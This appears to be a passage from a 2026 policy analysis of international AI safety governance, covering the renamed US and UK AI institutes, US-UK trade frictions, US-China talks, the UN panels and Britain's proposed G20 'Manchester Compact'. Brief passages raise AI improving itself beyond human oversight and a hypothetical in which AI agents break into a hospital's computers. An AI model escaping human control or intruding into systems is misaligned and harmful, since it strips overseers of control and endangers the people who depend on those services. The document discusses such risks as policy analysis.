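Three days later the UK government renamed its institute, replacing "safety" with "security", and said it would not focus on freedom of speech or bias. People harmed by biased models lost a possible investigator. In return, the institute got a mandate that a government of either party could defend, and closer ties to the intelligence agencies. The change did not shrink the institute. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) reports that the latest Budget put another £500 million into a package that includes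 testing frontier AI, although that money must also pay for cyber-defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

When the United States renamed its institute in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The department also gave the renamed body the task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That task could matter more to the Network than the name, because an American official can help write a common test method but may have to object when the EU or the UK makes passing that test a condition of sale. In defence of the changes, the body survived under an administration that disliked its original purpose, and it went on testing models, including Chinese ones. It might not have survived under another name.

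Trade disputes can also interrupt this work. In September 2025 Britain and the United States signed a technology agreement that included cooperation between their institutes. The United States suspended it in December because it wanted Britain to make concessions on its digital services tax and its rules for online platforms and food. American officials had a fair argument, since the text Britain signed made the deal depend on progress in wider trade talks.

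The suspension apparently did little damage to the technical work, since the two institutes still published their joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 seven months later. But it showed British ministers a possible risk of proposing a law that kept untested American models off the market. The United States could respond in a dispute over chicken or taxes, where the law would be hard for its supporters to defend.

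### The condition of the American institute

CAISSI got a new director in April 2026 who lost the job within days, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, CAISSI's parent institute, is now acting director. CAISSI's annual allocation would pay for 20 days of OpenAI's review of its agents' past behaviour, which costs more than $500,000 a day.

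CAISSI released a joint report on Kimi K3 in July, so it stopped publishing its research only recently. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that a White House office had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, sees a broader shift towards treating model safety as a national security matter. Officials can then keep their decisions secret, and risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights get less attention.

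Others told AP that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, since an institute can publish excellent reports without delaying any launches if nobody in power listens to it. By contrast, the White House cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models within hours in June. If CAISSI found a serious fault, direct access to the White House might lead to action faster than a report would.

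Customers, courts and foreign institutes cannot act on findings they never see. A compromise would be for CAISI to warn the White House first, then publish a version without dangerous details by a fixed date. A permanent director and a larger budget would also suggest that the White House wants to strengthen the institute rather than make it publish less.

Whichever side is right, the institute needs a clear job. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology and civil rights non-profit, asks what role is left for government testing when officials encourage the largest companies to hire their own evaluators. CAISI could draw on classified knowledge about weapons and deal with foreign governments that would rather not rely on a company's contractor. It would need enough staff to do both, which is hard on $10 million.

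### Six ways to continue

| Way forward | Who is in | Who is missing | What it could change for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work in the Network | The ten members | China and India | Fewer conflicting tests, but no duty to take one |
| A smaller coalition | Governments willing to go further, mostly middle powers | Probably the US and China | Lost sales, if the members bar untested models |
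| Two-country deals | Pairs such as Britain and Canada | Everybody else | Quicker warnings and requests for access |
| The US-China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments with the most frontier developers | Countries that would share the harm | At first very little; later, perhaps, a slowdown that also binds rivals |
| The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Experts from many countries; all UN members in the dialogue | The US opposed the panel | Public evidence that courts and lawmakers can use |
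| The Manchester Compact | The G20, if its members agree | Singapore; Kenya has no seat of its own | Disclosure and outside checks, if governments write them into law |

Officials who disagree about regulation can still agree on technical questions, such as how to report a margin of error. The argument for keeping the Network's work purely technical is that the Network has so far kept all ten members, despite the renaming of the American and British institutes, the trade dispute and the American request to withhold models from UK AISI.

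A shared arrangement only works while the test results have few consequences. If several members refused to admit models that failed a common test, American officials would have good reason to leave the group that designed it, or to weaken the test from inside. The members could lower that risk by having the Network agree only on methods, while each government decides separately, under its own law, what happens to a model that does badly. The United States could then stay in the technical group while objecting to a particular country's rule. It might still object to both, since everyone would know that governments were using the methods to apply such rules.

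A smaller coalition could impose those consequences. Without the United States, the Network's members produce roughly 30 percent of the world's output. If they also bought about 30 percent of AI services, they would be just above the threshold in the two-developer example, where barring untested models from 25 percent of the market makes a developer test whatever its rival does. That leaves almost no room for a member to drop out, and the EU accounts for more than half of the coalition's output. The trade dispute of 2025 shows how the United States could put pressure on members one at a time.

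A coalition might therefore do better to start with measures that cost American companies little, such as a shared duty to report incidents. Members could add conditions for market access once they made up a large enough share of the market and had agreed to support any country that faced retaliation.

Two governments can reach an agreement much faster than ten, and they can trust each other with secrets, but their deal is only as reliable as the relationship behind it. According to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026), on 22 September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced an AI partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure, and praised UK AISI for working side by side with the Americans. Two days later, news broke that the White House had asked developers to keep their newest models from UK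 AISI. The partnership may still protect power stations and hospitals, but it evidently did not settle who tests new models first.

### China and the United States

China has taken part in international discussions of AI risk. It signed the Bletchley Park and Paris declarations, and one of its developers, Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments. Its government wants the UN at the centre of AI governance and more help for developing countries. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. China is not in the Network, which began as a group of American allies and partners.

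There are reasonable arguments for excluding China from the Network. Members share methods for bringing out dangerous abilities in AI models, and a rival state could use those methods. A body that China helped to run might also treat controlling political speech as part of safety. But without China, the Network can do nothing about the fear American officials mention most, that American caution would let Chinese companies catch up. It can test Chinese open-weight models only after their release, and it has no channel for asking a Chinese developer to wait.

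Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing down AI development and also for tighter controls on chip exports to China, as The National points out. Chinese officials could see a joint slowdown combined with those controls as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Amodei would reply that democracies can safely slow down only if they are ahead. The American and Chinese governments would find a pause easier to accept if it set the same limit on training for each side and left chip exports for separate talks, although each would still have to trust the other's reports or let inspectors in.

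Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a July policy dialogue, came out two months before the United States and China agreed to talk. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement, which suggests that the two sides agreed to meet before they agreed on what to discuss.

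The incident channel is the more modest of the two parts, but it may prove more useful. Suppose an American developer's AI agents break into a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether this was an attack by the United States, and a call from Washington could stop them from retaliating. The channel would not make the developer test its next model for longer, but it could give both governments a record of such accidents and a reason to ask their own companies how they happened.

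The dialogue could do more in the long run because it includes the two governments whose agreement matters most in the two-country example. If each promised to require a test provided the other did too, developers in either country could no longer argue that the test would lose them the market to foreign rivals. The countries left out would also benefit from fewer accidents, but they would have no say in what the test covered. Two powers worried about cyber-attacks on each other might choose a test that ignored fraud in Kiswahili.

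### What the United Nations can add

The UN includes the missing countries. In August 2025 its General Assembly created two bodies on non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence once a year without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

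Neither body can inspect a model or order a developer to do anything. The panel could still affect companies, because a victim could cite its report in court as evidence that a safeguard the company left out was cheap and effective. But the panel will depend on published research, so it will know less about unreleased models than the institutes that test them.

The UN can be slow to move from discussion to rules, as its record on autonomous weapons shows. According to Dwan, the UN first debated these weapons in 2013, and a recent attempt to negotiate a binding treaty suffered a setback. She thinks diplomacy over military AI differs from diplomacy over AI in general, so the new bodies won't necessarily follow the same course. But many of the same governments are involved, and on civilian AI they would also have to overcome American opposition to a UN role.

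### Britain's proposal for the G20

The G20 is smaller than the UN and includes both the United States and China. Its 19 countries, the EU and the African Union produce about 85 percent of the world's output, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale la summitul* (2026). Britain takes over the presidency after the Miami summit in December 2026. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of Parliament that he wanted the members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during that year. It has four principles:

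- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

UK AISI's planned technical standards are meant as a basis for discussion.

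Burnham supported the proposal with a letter from the institute's directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The directors wrote, as quoted by The Straits Times, that the prospect of AI that improves itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They believe, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They know of no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

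The letter was also a political document. According to Politico, as summarised by the Greek site enikos.gr in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, Burnham asked the institute to set out its strongest concerns in time for his appearance before the committee. A letter written in response to that request will leave out some reassuring evidence. This is a milder version of the worry about CAISSI, since in both countries the head of government's office can influence what an institute says and when. Britain's institute at least published its letter, so other researchers can dispute it.

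The four principles differ in how easily governments can apply them. The second and third could change a developer's behaviour soon, because a government can set a deadline for reporting an incident or require a company to give a tester access. The first is much harder to apply. If the directors are right about current techniques, no developer could honestly promise control over a far more capable system. The principle would therefore stop such systems if governments read it strictly, but would allow everything companies already do if they read it loosely.

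Britain also wants other countries to accept independent checks that its own law does not require. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers data centres, would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital might have to report a break-in by an AI agent, but the bill does not place a general duty on the agent's developer. Britain's proposal would be more convincing if Britain gave UK AISI a right to test models before asking other countries to do the same, although developers might then launch elsewhere first.

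Politico's sources describe a plan in two stages. The first is a set of technical standards that companies could largely supervise themselves, many of which are already under discussion. The second is a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. Andrew Strait, who worked at UK AISI until August, pointed out that full standards would take years to develop. The July guidance from the Network, which Britain coordinates, would be an obvious starting point for the first stage, and a developer that already follows it would have little to change.

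Tim Clement-Jones, who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, thought the principles needed a lot of work, and an MP from Burnham's party said that neither the Chinese nor the US government knew what Britain wanted from the G20. People familiar with the preparations said Burnham's team had still been working on the principles the weekend before. His allies deny that he merely needed something to announce, and the former technology secretary Liz Kendall says the government was discussing AI as a theme for the G20 presidency before he took office.

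### What to expect from Miami

The leaders meet on 14 and 15 December at a Florida resort owned by President Trump's family (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). Trump has told Fox News that Xi plans to come, according to the Russian site aif.ru (*Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). The governments with the most developers will therefore be in the same place as Britain takes over. Patrick (*G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, 2026) reported in July that Washington was emptying the agenda and saw the summit largely as an occasion for the two presidents to meet.

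The American hosts of the G20 have reduced its 16 working groups to four tracks, with deregulation and new technology among the main themes. Their position on AI also conflicts with any ambitious compact. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a White House official wanted members to set up no new institutions for overseeing the technology. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust. The G20 cannot force members to do anything, but both sides care about its exact wording because national officials often cite it when they make rules at home.

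Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. He told the UN in September that small working groups drew up principles then for each country to put into practice. The G20 effort also created a permanent institution, the Financial Stability Board, which still monitors risks to the financial system. Under the American condition, a Manchester Compact could not create anything similar. Its members would have to rely on existing bodies, and the Network is the nearest thing to a secretariat for AI testing. The American view has some merit, because a new body would need years to hire people whom the institutes already employ. But China and India are not in the Network, and it has no power to ask a government for an explanation.

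British officials expect the war in Ukraine to dominate in Miami and do not expect a separate session on AI. They plan to raise the four principles in private, and detailed negotiation would begin in 2027. The G20 decides by consensus, so Russia could block a text. Hornung (2026), in *Burnham*, reports that British sanctions will keep President Vladimir Putin out of the Manchester summit, which gives Moscow little reason to help its host succeed. Burnham said it "feels challenging" for Britain to bring Washington and Beijing together on supervising AI, but that governments had to aim for a global agreement. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) also concludes that Burnham needs both the United States and China.

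The timetable may be a bigger problem than the text. According to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026), leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. That is almost a year after Burnham warned that the world was at a tipping point, and he has acknowledged that governments cannot wait for the summit.

Some in his government therefore speak of a coalition of the willing, which could adopt the standards before the rest of the G20 agrees. Politico compares this with the coalition of the same name for Ukraine, which has spent almost two years on a security plan without producing one. Companies might move sooner. On 4 December executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others attended the launch of King Charles's Dumfries House Principles, under which developers and those who deploy their models "should share a proportionate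 responsibility for foreseeable harms". The principles are not meant to shape regulation, but if a coalition wrote this one into liability law, developers would pay for a larger share of the harm. The coalition could do this without waiting for the meetings in Miami or Manchester.
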